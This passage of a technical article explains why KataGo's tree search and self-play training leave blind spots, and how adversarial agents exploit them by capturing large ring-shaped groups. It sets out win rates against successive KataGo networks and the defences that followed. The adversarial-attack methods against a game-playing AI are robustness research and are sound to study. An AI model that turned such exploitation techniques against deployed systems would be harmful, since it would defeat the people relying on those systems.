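KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, says that the new network gives significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. It doesn't mention rings, and a brief search found no test of the new networks on them. If the networks learned from KataGo's recent games, which include many rings, a good result could come from that training rather than the architecture. A fair test would train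 a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, without the added rings, and then train a new adversary against each.

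## Monte Carlo tree search in Go: why deep search repeats the network's errors

KataGo's search relies on its network both to choose which continuations to examine and to evaluate them, so it often repeats the network's errors. Although KataGo examines thousands of continuations before each move, its search may not reveal that a ring is in danger until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues' adversary won most of its games even when KataGo made ten million visits per move.

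### The PUCT formula

Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position. At every position $s$ on the way, it takes the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

Researchers call this rule PUCT, for "predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees". The first term, $Q(s,a)$, is the average of the value network's estimates for all the positions the search has reached through move $a$, from the point of view of the player to move. If a line reaches the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the estimate. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected, and it has four parts:

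- $P(s,a)$, the prior, is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits the move has had. The bonus shrinks as this number grows.
- $\sum_b N(s,b)$ is the number of visits that all the moves in the position have had together, so the bonus of an ignored move slowly rises.
- $c$ is a constant that sets how much the bonus counts against the average value.

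If several moves have the same average value, the search divides its visits among them roughly in proportion to the policy network's priors. The priors therefore determine which moves the search explores until differences in value shift visits to other moves.

### A refutation with a tiny prior

Suppose KataGo considers a move that leaves its ring open to capture. The policy network gives the opponent's ordinary reply a prior of 0.9 and the reply that starts the capture a prior of 0.001, and the value network rates both equally. The table shows each reply's bonus with $c = 1$ if every visit so far has gone to the ordinary reply.

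| Visits so far | Bonus of the ordinary reply | Bonus of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 900 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The search first visits the refutation after about 900 visits to this position. One visit may be enough if the value network now rates the ring as lost, because the refutation's average value then jumps and the search visits it more often. But KataGo's value network often rates a ring as safe until one move before the capture. The visit then returns the same value as before, and the search has to go deeper.

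If the capture needs a second move that is just as unlikely, the position before that move must also receive about 900 visits. If the moves have equal values, the search sends only about one visit in a thousand to that position, so the second move gets its first visit after about 900,000 visits to the original position. A third such move would raise the number to about 900 million. These priors are only an illustration. In a real capture, the policy network will give some of the moves higher priors, so the search will need far fewer visits.

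KataGo delays unlikely moves further by giving each unvisited move the average value of the position minus a deduction, which grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. If the deduction in the example came to 0.1 times the square root of that total, the search would not try the refutation until nearly 11,000 visits, instead of 900. The rule saves computation in most positions, where moves with tiny priors are bad.

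### Averaging over positions with the same mistake

The search averages the values it collects, which reduces random errors but not shared ones. If each of 1,000 estimates is off by 0.5 in a random direction, their average is typically off by about 0.016. If all 1,000 are too high by 0.5, the average is also too high by 0.5, and adding more estimates with the same error would not change it. Positions a few moves apart usually contain the same ring, so the network tends to make the same mistake in all of them.

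Averaging also slows the search's response when it finally finds the refutation. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, calculate the delay. If a move has had $n$ visits with an average value of $q$, and every further visit returns a win (+1), the number of visits needed to raise the average to $\tau$ is

$$n\,\frac{\tau - q}{1-\tau} .$$

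Suppose a position has had 10,000 visits and its average value for the attacker is −0.9, which is nearly lost. Even if every later visit reaches the winning capture, the average needs another 9,000 visits to rise to zero. KataGo's alternative moves then also have to catch up in visits, because the search normally plays the move with the most visits.

Ramanujan and colleagues tested how misleading early samples affect the search, using artificial games with two moves per position. One of the first player's two opening moves won, and the other looked better on average but lost to a refutation deep in the tree. When the winning plan was short and the refutation deep, the search needed about 560 simulations to settle on the winning move if its first samples favoured that move, and about 3,800 if they favoured the other.

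### Search traps in chess

The same researchers had already found this weakness in chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied UCT, an older form of tree search that has no policy network and tries every move at least once, so it can't skip a move because of a low prior.

A level-$k$ trap is a position in which a player has just made a bad move and the opponent can force a win within $k$ levels of the game tree. Such traps were common even in chess games between grandmasters, where roughly 12% of the positions 47 half-moves into the game offered the player a move into a trap of level 5 or less.

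A minimax search examines every continuation to a fixed depth, assuming best play from both sides, and finds a level-$k$ trap by looking $k+1$ levels ahead. UCT recognised traps of levels 1 and 3 but had trouble with deeper ones. In one position with a level-5 trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066 and the move it considered best at −0.056, though the losing move's true value was −1.

The researchers then started UCT inside the trap, so that every simulation explored it. Even when UCT searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it usually valued the level-5 and level-7 traps above −0.15. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its simulations at depths beyond the forced win, following promising lines far into the game without establishing that the opponent could already force a win.

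In 2010, Ramanujan and colleagues considered such traps unlikely in Go, because the game is decided by territory across the whole board and rarely ends abruptly. The ring attack is an exception, although the game continues after the capture. It therefore fits the broader idea of a soft trap from their other paper, in which a bad move lets the opponent force a large advantage rather than an immediate win. They found at least one soft trap in 26 of 50 grandmaster chess games.

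AlphaZero later showed that tree search can play very strong chess with a good network, so these traps don't rule out the method. UCT usually evaluates a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, which gives a much cruder estimate than a trained network does. But these crude estimates were only part of its difficulty in chess. When Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the random games with GNU Chess's evaluation function, UCT with 50,000 simulations still only matched a minimax search two levels deep that used the same function.

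In theory, more search can even lead to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) constructs games in which a player in a winning position has only one winning move. Deep in the game tree, the share of won positions is nearly the same below the winning move as below a losing one. A search that averages evaluations over each subtree can therefore hardly distinguish the two moves, even if every evaluation is correct.

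Their theorem applies only when the exploration constant is extremely large. With 1,000 simulations, the constant would have to be about 8,500, while Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 for chess. The effect appeared in experiments on a range of artificial games, but that is weak evidence about KataGo, which evaluated rings more accurately with more search.

### Training on the search's own choices

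In ordinary supervised learning, a network's mistakes don't change the labels. In AlphaZero-style training, they do, because the policy network learns from the search's visit counts. If the search makes $N(s,a)$ visits to move $a$, the target probability for that move is proportional to

$$N(s,a)^{1/\tau},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ (a different quantity from the target value above) controls how strongly the training favours the most visited moves. With $\tau = 1$, the target is simply the move's share of the visits.

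In the example, a search of 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used, never visits the refutation. The refutation's training target is therefore 0, so training lowers its prior and makes the next search even less likely to find it. KataGo increased its full searches from 600 visits per move to 1,000 and later to 1,500, and used 100 to 250 for the smaller searches in between. Even with 1,500 visits, the refutation gets a single visit and a target of 0.07%, which is below its original prior of 0.1%.

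The value network reinforces the error because it learns from games in which neither player's search found the refutation. The next search is then even less likely to examine the refutation.

Self-play can still correct some of these errors. The network may assign a refutation a higher probability because of what it learns in similar positions, and the random noise that self-play adds at the start of each search sometimes leads the search to try an unlikely move. But because this noise applies only to the first move, it doesn't help the search find the second or third unlikely move in a sequence.

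### Disagreement between the policy and value networks

The policy network and the value network can also contradict each other. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) points out that AlphaZero's training penalises each network's errors separately and never requires the two to agree. The policy network may strongly favour a winning move in a position that the value network considers lost.

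One study began with noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check every position. The agent quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent. Yet its value network made severe errors in about 4% of all legal positions, confidently predicting a loss in a won position or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that the agent had seldom or never visited in training. The agent could therefore play well without a good value network in every position, because search hid the errors.

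To find errors in larger games, Grupen and colleagues made a trained agent play against itself and always choose the move with the lowest probability after the search. In 100,000 games, this produced 10,241 badly evaluated endgame positions in a four-by-four version of noughts and crosses and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared errors were 2.63 and 2.36, while always predicting a draw would give an error of at most 1. The researchers kept only positions with errors above 1, which partly explains the high averages.

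They measured disagreement as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two lists of move probabilities. The first comes from the search. The second comes from the value network's ratings of the positions one move ahead, and gives move $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{v_a}$, where $v_a$ is the value after that move. The divergence is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ.

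The measure exaggerates the disagreement because values lie between −1 and +1, which keeps the second list from ever giving a move a probability close to 1. Suppose a position has seven legal moves, one winning and six losing, and both networks are perfect. The search gives the winning move a probability of 1, but the second list gives it only 0.55, so the divergence is 0.59 even though the networks agree completely. Grupen and colleagues report a divergence of 0.975 for their Connect Four positions, and some of that must come from how they built the measure.

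Their remedy makes the agent sometimes choose moves from the value network's ratings during training. It also adds rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose value differs most from the original's. In Connect Four this reduced the measured disagreement by 56% and the value error by 45%, and the agent learned to play well faster. The drop in value error is the more convincing result, since the disagreement measure has the flaw above and the remedy trains the agent on something close to that measure.

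Nobody has shown that this remedy helps in Go. Disagreement between the two networks can even help a search, because a correct value network can expose a bad suggestion by the policy network, as it did in the chess position modelled on Nim. Rings are harder because both networks are wrong. The policy network gives the defence too little weight, and the value network underestimates the danger in the positions that follow.

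### The ring attack against deeper search

Wang and colleagues measured how the adversary's win rate changed as KataGo searched more. The adversary itself used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first row shows the version patched against early passing, and the other two show the unpatched program, which lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. With only 50 games, the attacker's true win rate could plausibly be between 69% and 91% at one million visits, and between 58% and 84% at ten million. The drop from 4,096 visits is therefore clear, but the difference between one and ten million could be due to chance.

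Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. To finish these games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 search threads in parallel. This makes each visit somewhat less useful because the threads don't wait for one another's results.

Search helped far less against the adversary than it would have against an ordinary opponent. Wang and colleagues estimate that raising an earlier KataGo network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits made it about 834 Elo points stronger, and that its rating grows with the logarithm of its visits. At that rate, going from 4,096 to ten million visits adds about 1,660 points. That would cut an ordinary opponent's win rate from 97% to about 0.25%, but the adversary still won 72% of its games. This extrapolates far beyond the measurements, but the gap between the two win rates would be large even if the gain in strength were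 much smaller.

The 82% figure may understate the weakness. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, but in five of them it had reached a winning position before making a mistake that let the ring escape. Its look-ahead had assumed that KataGo would play without search. When Wang and colleagues made it simulate KataGo's search, it found a winning move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them, and another needed 100,000.

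More search improved KataGo's judgment, apart from any effect on the adversary's predictions. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each at its last chance to win, and had it search them again. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. The adversary in these games was an older version that had never trained against an opponent using more than 256 visits.

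The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. The capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in 25 games at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after it in 25 games at ten million visits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary learned to favour positions where the search needs to look further ahead, though deeper search may also have filtered out the easier traps.

### Attacks that deeper search defeats

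Other attacks fail against even moderate search. Wang and colleagues' first adversary, which tricked KataGo into passing too early, won all 160 of its test games against KataGo without search. It won only 15% when KataGo used eight visits and could not win at 32 or more. Search stops this attack because two passes in a row end the game, so a short sequence of moves reaches an actual result that doesn't depend on the network's evaluation.

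The gift attack that Tseng and colleagues found is also short and weakens quickly with more search. But it still works at 512 visits, far above the 64 they consider superhuman.

Attacks that target the same type of group can differ in how well they survive search. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against a version of KataGo hardened by repeated training against earlier attacks. This adversary also captured rings, and they called it the "atari" attack because it left many of its own stones in atari. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. At 65,536 visits, a different ring attack won 42% against the same version, and another won 56% against KataGo's regular network from May 2024.

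The length of the trap probably explains much of the difference. In one game the team analysed, the atari attack captured the ring one move after KataGo's fatal mistake. In a game won by the adversary that still worked against deep search, the ring was already lost 38 moves before the capture. Two games are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the measurements of moves before capture at low and high search.

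Search also increases the computation needed to find an attack, since the victim has to search during the adversary's training games. For the atari attack, raising KataGo from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the computing power. Tseng and colleagues therefore use the computation needed to train an adversary as one measure of robustness. By that measure, search improves robustness even when a successful attack still exists.

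### Exact in the limit

Under standard assumptions, tree search plays perfectly if it runs for long enough. A neglected move's exploration bonus grows without limit as other moves receive visits, so the search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero. It also reaches the ends of more and more games, where the rules determine the result and the value network is no longer needed. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2006 proof that UCT identifies the best move in the limit.

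In Go, practical searches stop far short of the limit. At ten million visits, the fatal mistake comes an average of eight moves before the capture. If a player has 200 legal moves at each turn, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of that length. A search only has to examine the right ones, but the network's priors may steer it away from them. Nguyen and Ramanujan also cite a worst case for UCT in which the time to converge grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

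Ramanujan and colleagues found slower growth in their games with two moves per turn. Search time grew by a factor of about 2.4 for every two additional levels of depth, compared with a factor of 4 for examining the whole tree. It grows because the opponent keeps switching to another reply, and the search has to find an answer to each one. In Go, the opponent has far more replies to choose from.

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo would need in five positions from games it had lost at one million visits. Each position was its last chance to win, and even with a billion visits it chose a losing move in all five. At ten million visits an hour, each of those decisions would take more than four days. Positions from lost games are probably harder than average, but they are also the kind that an adversary learns to produce.

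## KataGo's training recipe: noise and varied starting positions

When a search of a billion visits still misses the right move, only a better network can help, and KataGo's network learns only from positions reached in its training games. Two copies of one agent that always played their preferred move would repeat much the same game. KataGo therefore randomises its self-play in many ways. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes most of them, and KataGo's developers have since documented several more.

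### Noise and temperature

Before each full search, KataGo mixes noise into the policy network's probabilities for the move it is about to choose:

$$P(a) = 0.75\,p(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a).$$

Here $p(a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $\eta$ is a random list of probabilities with most of its weight on a few moves. KataGo's developers loosely describe the effect as choosing about ten legal moves at random and adding about 2.5 percentage points to the prior of each. On an empty board with 361 legal moves, each move has about a 3% chance of being chosen.

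In the previous section's example, the search first tried a refutation with a prior of 0.001 after about 900 visits. If the noise favours that move, its prior rises to about 0.026 and the ordinary reply's prior falls from 0.9 to about 0.68, so the search tries the refutation after about 26 visits. When noise is on, KataGo also waives its usual deduction for unvisited moves at this first step.

The developers noticed that the moves KataGo overlooks usually have tiny priors that are still higher than those of plainly bad moves. In three positions that an older network misjudged, the correct move had a prior of only 0.008%, 0.03% or 0.11%, but it still ranked above almost every arbitrary move. Since 2020 KataGo has spread half the noise evenly over all legal moves and concentrated the other half on moves whose priors stand out like this. If twenty moves on an empty board stood out, each would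 receive noise roughly nine times as often as before. The developers have not tested this change in a controlled run, and they call the evidence for it only suggestive.

The program also picks some moves at random, with probabilities set by the visit counts and a temperature, as in the formula for training targets. The temperature starts at 0.8 and decays towards 0.2 as the game goes on. If one move has 90% of the visits and another has 10%, the program plays the second move 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.8, but only about once in 59,000 times at 0.2. Most of this variety therefore comes early in the game.

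A separate temperature flattens the policy network's move probabilities, or priors, before the search, so that early in the game a split of 90% to 10% becomes about 85% to 15%. Without this correction, repeated training would slowly push the alternatives towards zero, because a search tends to concentrate its visits slightly more than the priors do, even when the moves are equally good. The correction protects only moves that the search rates as equal to the favourite, not moves that it keeps undervaluing. The developers say that noise helps undervalued moves but doesn't by itself stop their priors from sinking towards zero.

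### Forced visits and two lengths of search

A noisy move can be good and still get only one visit, because the value network's first estimate of it is too low. Wu's remedy is to guarantee a minimum number of visits to every move that has had at least one:

$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\sum_b N(b)} .$$

With 600 total visits and a prior of 0.025, the minimum is about five visits. Because of the square root, the forced visits take up a smaller share of longer searches.

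Most moves boosted by noise are bad, and a policy network trained on the forced visits would learn to suggest those moves. After the search, KataGo subtracts the forced visits from the training target unless the move's value justifies them, and it removes any move left with a single visit. In Wu's tests, a program without forced visits and this pruning needed about 1.25 times as much computation to reach the same rating. But a refutation that still looks bad after its five visits ends up with a target of about zero, as it would have without forced visits.

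Wu's other change to the search addresses a conflict between the training needs of the two networks. The value network learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy network benefits from long searches. KataGo gives a random quarter of moves a full search, at first of 600 visits, and the others a fast search of 100. Only the full searches become training examples. The average is 225 visits per move, so the same computation yields about 2.7 times as many games as it would if every move got a full search. A program with a fixed search length needed 1.37 times as much computation to reach the same rating. The fast searches use no noise, so about three in four moves in a training game are played without it.

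Since 2020, KataGo has also repeated surprising positions in its training data. Each fully searched position in a game keeps half its normal weight, and the other half of the total is divided among these positions in proportion to how far the search's choice differed from the policy network's. If a game has ten such positions and one accounts for half of the total difference, that position appears in the data three times. The developers count this among the larger improvements of their 2020 training run. It makes the network learn faster only from what the search has already discovered.

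### Openings, branches and board sizes

Other techniques change the games themselves. Several adjust komi, the points that White receives for moving second, to keep an unusual game even.

| Device | How often | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Random opening | Every game | The policy network chooses the first moves without search, about 14 on average on a 19×19 board |
| Odd early move | 5% of games | The program picks three to ten legal moves at random and plays the one that the network rates best |
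| Side branch | 2.5% of positions | The program tries another move and searches the position after it, to make one extra training example |
| Handicap | 5% of games | Black gets up to three extra moves at the start |
| Smaller board | 62.5% of games, later 50% | The board is between 9×9 and 18×18, with larger sizes more common |

Three quarters of side branches end after one move, so they mostly teach the network to answer a single strange move. The odd early move leads to a complete game, but the network chooses that move, so it won't pick one that it wrongly rates as terrible.

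Wu wanted these techniques to make KataGo useful for analysing amateur games, in which both sides reach positions that strong players would avoid. He did not expect them to make it much stronger, and he did not measure their effects separately. They did not remove the blind spots, since KataGo had trained with them for years when Wang and colleagues' adversary learned to capture its rings.

The developers report that, at least up to the level of human professionals, KataGo learned as fast on mixed board sizes as it would have on 19×19 alone, or slightly faster. They also report that networks trained on boards up to 19×19 play at a high level on boards with sides in the 20s and 30s, but that seems too generous for the largest boards. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the official networks start to behave nonsensically when the sides are in the 30s, and a network trained further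 on large boards beats them almost every time.

### Ten unusual moves in a row

All of this noise acts on one move at a time, but a plan like the ring attack works only if the player follows it through over successive moves.

Suppose a plan needs ten moves in a row that the player would normally reject, and that noise favours the right one each time with a probability of 3%. The probability of all ten is

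$$0.03^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-16}.$$

Even if each of KataGo's 57 million games offered 200 chances to start such a sequence, the expected number of complete sequences would be only about 0.000007. This is an overestimate, because the search may reject a move that the noise favours, and three quarters of the moves have no noise.

The calculation assumes that every move in the plan looks bad until the end. If the third move already makes the position look better, the search will find the rest. Local noise can therefore discover plans that improve the position along the way, but it is very unlikely to discover one whose benefit stays hidden until the last moves, such as capturing a ring that the value network rates as safe.

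The ten moves are much easier to find if a game starts with the first eight already on the board. Only two moves then have to come from noise, and the probability rises to about 9 in 10,000. Varied starting positions also reduce the mismatch between self-play and an opponent's games, which was a factor of 970 in the earlier example with rings. If 1% of training games began from positions with a ring, that factor would fall to about 88.

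### Go-Exploit: starting from an archive

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) systematically tested varied starting positions. Its method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions and starts each self-play game either from the normal opening position or, with a fixed probability, from a random archived position. Play then proceeds as in AlphaZero, including noise and random choices over the first few moves. Because games can start from archived positions, these random choices occur throughout the game instead of only in the opening.

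Two of the four versions stored positions from self-play games, and the other two stored positions that had only come up in the search. The versions also differed in how long they kept old positions. The table gives the range across the four, with 30 training runs for each.

| | Connect Four | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero, early in training | 48–58% | 75–80% |
| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero, end of training | 59–64% | 64–67% |
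| AlphaZero's value error in its own games | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| Go-Exploit's value error in its own games | 0.151–0.170 | 0.214–0.241 |

Trudeau and Bowling measured value errors in games from the normal opening position and found that Go-Exploit predicted the results better than AlphaZero, although it had trained on fewer of these games. Go-Exploit also reached more distinct positions overall, especially late in the game. In Connect Four, the number of distinct positions AlphaZero reached began to fall sharply at the tenth move, where its random choices stopped.

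Shorter games may also have contributed to the improvement. Games that start partway through end sooner, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many for the same amount of training data, and its value network trained on about twice as many independent results. Trudeau and Bowling suggest both this explanation and the more varied positions, but their experiments don't separate the two.

They also added KataGo's random openings and branches to AlphaZero in Connect Four. These helped only slightly, and much less than Go-Exploit. Adding KataGo's branches to Go-Exploit made no clear difference, but forced visits and mixed search lengths each improved it. The weak results for the branches fit Wu's low expectations for them, though Connect Four is a small game.

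The Go-Exploit results don't show that it is harder to exploit than AlphaZero, because nobody trained an adversary against either agent. Go-Exploit's archive contains only positions that the agent's own games or searches have reached. It can also hold several copies of the same position, so it favours common ones. In 9×9 Go, the two agents reached similar final win rates against a fixed reference program, so the main gain there was faster learning.

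### A diverse team inside one network

An agent can also vary its positions by learning several styles of play. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained one chess network to play as a team of ten. An extra input tells the network which player it is, and all ten share the same parameters. The first player tries only to win. The other nine also receive a reward for playing differently:

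$$r^i = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \psi^i - \psi^j \rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\phi\cdot(\psi^i - \psi^j).$$

Here $\phi$ describes where the pieces stand in the current position, $\psi^i$ is the average of $\phi$ over player $i$'s games, and $j$ is the teammate whose average is closest. Player $i$ earns a reward for putting pieces where $j$ seldom does. The reward falls to zero when the two averages are a distance $\ell_0$ apart, and beyond that distance it pulls the players back together. This stops them from adopting absurd styles just to be different.

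The team played as many training games in total as an ordinary AlphaZero agent, and its best player was 30 Elo points stronger than that agent. When all ten players searched and the program chose among them by comparing their search results, the team was 50 points stronger. The players castled at different times, preferred different pawn structures and specialised in different openings.

These are modest gains in rating, and Zahavy and colleagues' experiments on chess puzzles are more relevant to blind spots. They collected two sets of puzzles that confuse strong programs. The Challenge set contains puzzles with several steps, and the Penrose set contains blocked positions, many of them draws that programs misjudge, including one devised by Roger Penrose. They tested an ordinary AlphaZero agent with a million simulations per position, then retrained it with some self-play games starting from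 the puzzles. They never gave the agent the solutions.

| Where self-play starts | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opening position | 12% | 4% |
| Also from the puzzles themselves | 76% | 96% |
| Also from some Penrose-set puzzles, tested on the others | not run | 88% |
| Also from one Penrose position, tested on a second | not run | 12% |

An agent with the same network design and training method solved almost all of the Penrose set once its self-play included those positions, so missing experience explains most of the original failure. Its value network also correctly rated the original Penrose position as a draw, while the first agent's had predicted a win. Three further changes, which mostly added variety to the games that began from puzzles, raised the Challenge score to 94% and the Penrose score to 100%.

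The last two rows set a limit on the method. Practice on some positions carried over to others of the same kind but hardly at all to a different kind. Someone therefore has to know roughly what a blind spot looks like before varied starting positions can remove it. (The percentages are also coarse. The Challenge scores correspond to 17 puzzles, although the paper says the set has 15.)

### KataGo's 9×9 network

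KataGo's developers ran into the same problem when they began building an opening book for 9×9 Go, a large tree of early positions, each evaluated by a deep search. They abandoned the first attempt after a few months in early 2023 because the network misjudged too many important lines of play. They then spent about three months training a copy of the main network only on 9×9 games, using three strong graphics cards.

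According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, a release note, those games began from a wide mixture of positions:

- the opening tree from the abandoned book, which covered a great variety of lines despite its poor evaluations;
- blind spots that people had found by hand;
- games between top programs, human professionals and amateurs;
- games between versions of KataGo, including some in which one side had far more computing power;
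- openings and handicap patterns specified by hand.

In some fast tests with varied openings, the new network was up to 200 Elo points stronger on 9×9 than the main one. The developers warn that this figure depends heavily on the openings, because programs at this level often beat each other in a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), depending on which lines each has learned. They also expect the new network to have different blind spots and to play a small share of positions worse than the main network.

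An earlier misjudgement involved Black's first move on the 3-4 point, the third line from one edge and the fourth from another. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* explains that older networks disliked this move but found it playable after deep analysis. Hundreds of millions of search visits for the abandoned book had found no refutation. Black survived through one narrow line of forced moves that often led to a whole-board fight.

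The new network also evaluated Black as surviving in those lines, but it preferred a different tenth move for White, a simple extension that seems to win. White's advantage becomes clear only about eight moves later. An enormous search guided by the old network had missed this move, and KataGo found it only after three months of training on better-chosen positions. Wu warned in *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!* that a deeper analysis might reverse the verdict again. A 9×9 enthusiast replied that White's tenth move was familiar, but the combination that makes it work was not.

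### What larger opening books corrected

The search that builds the book also finds blind spots. KataGo's developers say the program searches a position, adds its top move to the book, then searches again with that move banned. In the earlier example, banning the ordinary reply, which has a prior of 0.9, would raise the refutation's share of the probability from 0.1% to 1%, and each further ban would raise it again. The developers say this was extremely effective at exposing errors down to the depth the book reaches.

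In February 2026 they enlarged the 9×9 books by about 70%. The new books resolved various blind spots and missed lines, and some lines a few moves into the game changed from a draw to a win or a loss. The forum post *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most openings rated as draws stayed draws and that, as far as its author knows, no major opening was refuted. Evaluations flipped completely from winning to losing only fairly deep in the tree.

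Many of the large changes happened where the old book already showed signs of uncertainty. Either the move had been rated close to a draw but a few percent worse than the preferred one, or its estimated score looked suspicious. These errors are much less dangerous than KataGo's errors with rings, where it estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. But the search can only reveal errors that its own network eventually recognises, so an error made with as much confidence as the one with rings could remain after any number of updates.

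Board size also matters a great deal. On 7×7, the developers' main lines hardly changed while the book grew fiftyfold, and they think most of those lines are optimal but have no proof. On 8×8, the program's evaluation of a line sometimes reversed after millions of visits. On 9×9, its evaluations are uncertain as early as the second move, and a 19×19 board has more than four times as many points.

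### The cost of training on rare positions

The 9×9 network improved at 9×9 but lost some of what it had learned about 19×19. Its training included a tiny number of games on boards from 7×7 to 11×11, which kept it somewhat sensitive to board size. But after months without 19×19 games, its evaluations on that board had become worse and drifted away from even, and it had lost some joseki, the standard corner sequences. The developers tell people not to use it on any size other than 9×9.

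More extreme specialisation works the same way. In 2019 the developers trained a network on a single position, problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from the 1700s. Some call this the hardest Go problem in the world. The network found several key moves that human analysts had missed. A volunteer later spent close to a year training a stronger network for the same problem.

A little variety in training need not weaken ordinary play. Go-Exploit became stronger in ordinary games even though fewer of its training games were ordinary ones, and training on mixed board sizes didn't slow KataGo down. Variety becomes a risk when rare positions crowd out common ones, or when the network lacks the capacity to learn both well.

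Training only for ordinary strength also has a drawback. *Extra Networks* includes a small network, posted in September 2025, that its creator seems to have optimised for direct matches against superhuman programs. The developers warn that this network may play poorly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

The number of different blind spots is a harder limit. If each kind of position needed 1% of the training games, a developer could easily cover the few kinds that people have found so far, including rings, which KataGo has practised since December 2022, but a hundred kinds would use up all the games. The network would also have to keep practising each kind, because it can quickly lose a skill it no longer uses, as the 9×9 network did.

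## KataGo after 2022: whether more training closes the gaps

Since December 2022, up to a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions containing rings, so its later networks show how much training on them helps. Wu wrote the first positions by hand and added others as players online found more kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Three times over the next year and a half, researchers froze the KataGo network that was current at the time and trained new adversaries against it.

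### Three attacks on the retrained networks

According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website, by May 2023 KataGo could beat the original adversary without search, winning 1,882 of 2,000 games. It had lost every such game before its training was seeded with positions from the attack.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the May 2023 network. After another 168 million training steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games, the true rate at 100,000 visits could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board, where the original had used a corner. KataGo may have learned to detect rings only near the corners, which would leave it vulnerable to this change, but one adversary's behavior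 is weak evidence for that.

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's strongest network as of December 2023, which had trained on rings for a year. Besides the gift attack, they trained a ring adversary that won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They called it the "continuous" adversary because, over several months of training, they repeatedly updated its victim to KataGo's latest network.

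In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the seeded games. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary won 3% of its games at 4,096 visits. KataGo had needed several hundred million training steps to learn to resist the original adversary, and it learned this defence faster.

Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, starting from the May 2023 adversary. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They named it the "big" adversary after the large, oblong rings it captures. It was still improving when they stopped, but its training games by then took a lot of compute because KataGo was searching so deeply. A human expert also reproduced its attack against the December 2023 network.

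The table compares the ring adversaries. Each adversary's training includes that of any earlier adversary it started from.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before seeding | Original | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 3,378 | 13% |
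| December 2023 | Continuous | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the June 2022 network took 21,681 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues had estimated about 15,900, so they reported that training the original adversary took 14% as much compute as training the network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

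Wu's seeded games were a tiny part of a training run that aims mainly at playing strength. Tseng and colleagues also tested a defence that put robustness first, which they call iterated adversarial training. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and in each round they did the following:

1. They trained the victim further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
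2. When the victim's win rate stopped rising, they froze it.
3. They trained the adversary further against the frozen victim.

The victim played against the adversary, so nobody had to write positions by hand or know what the attack looked like. The last column gives the most search the victim used while the adversary trained against it.

| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Victim's highest visits |
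|---|---|---|---|
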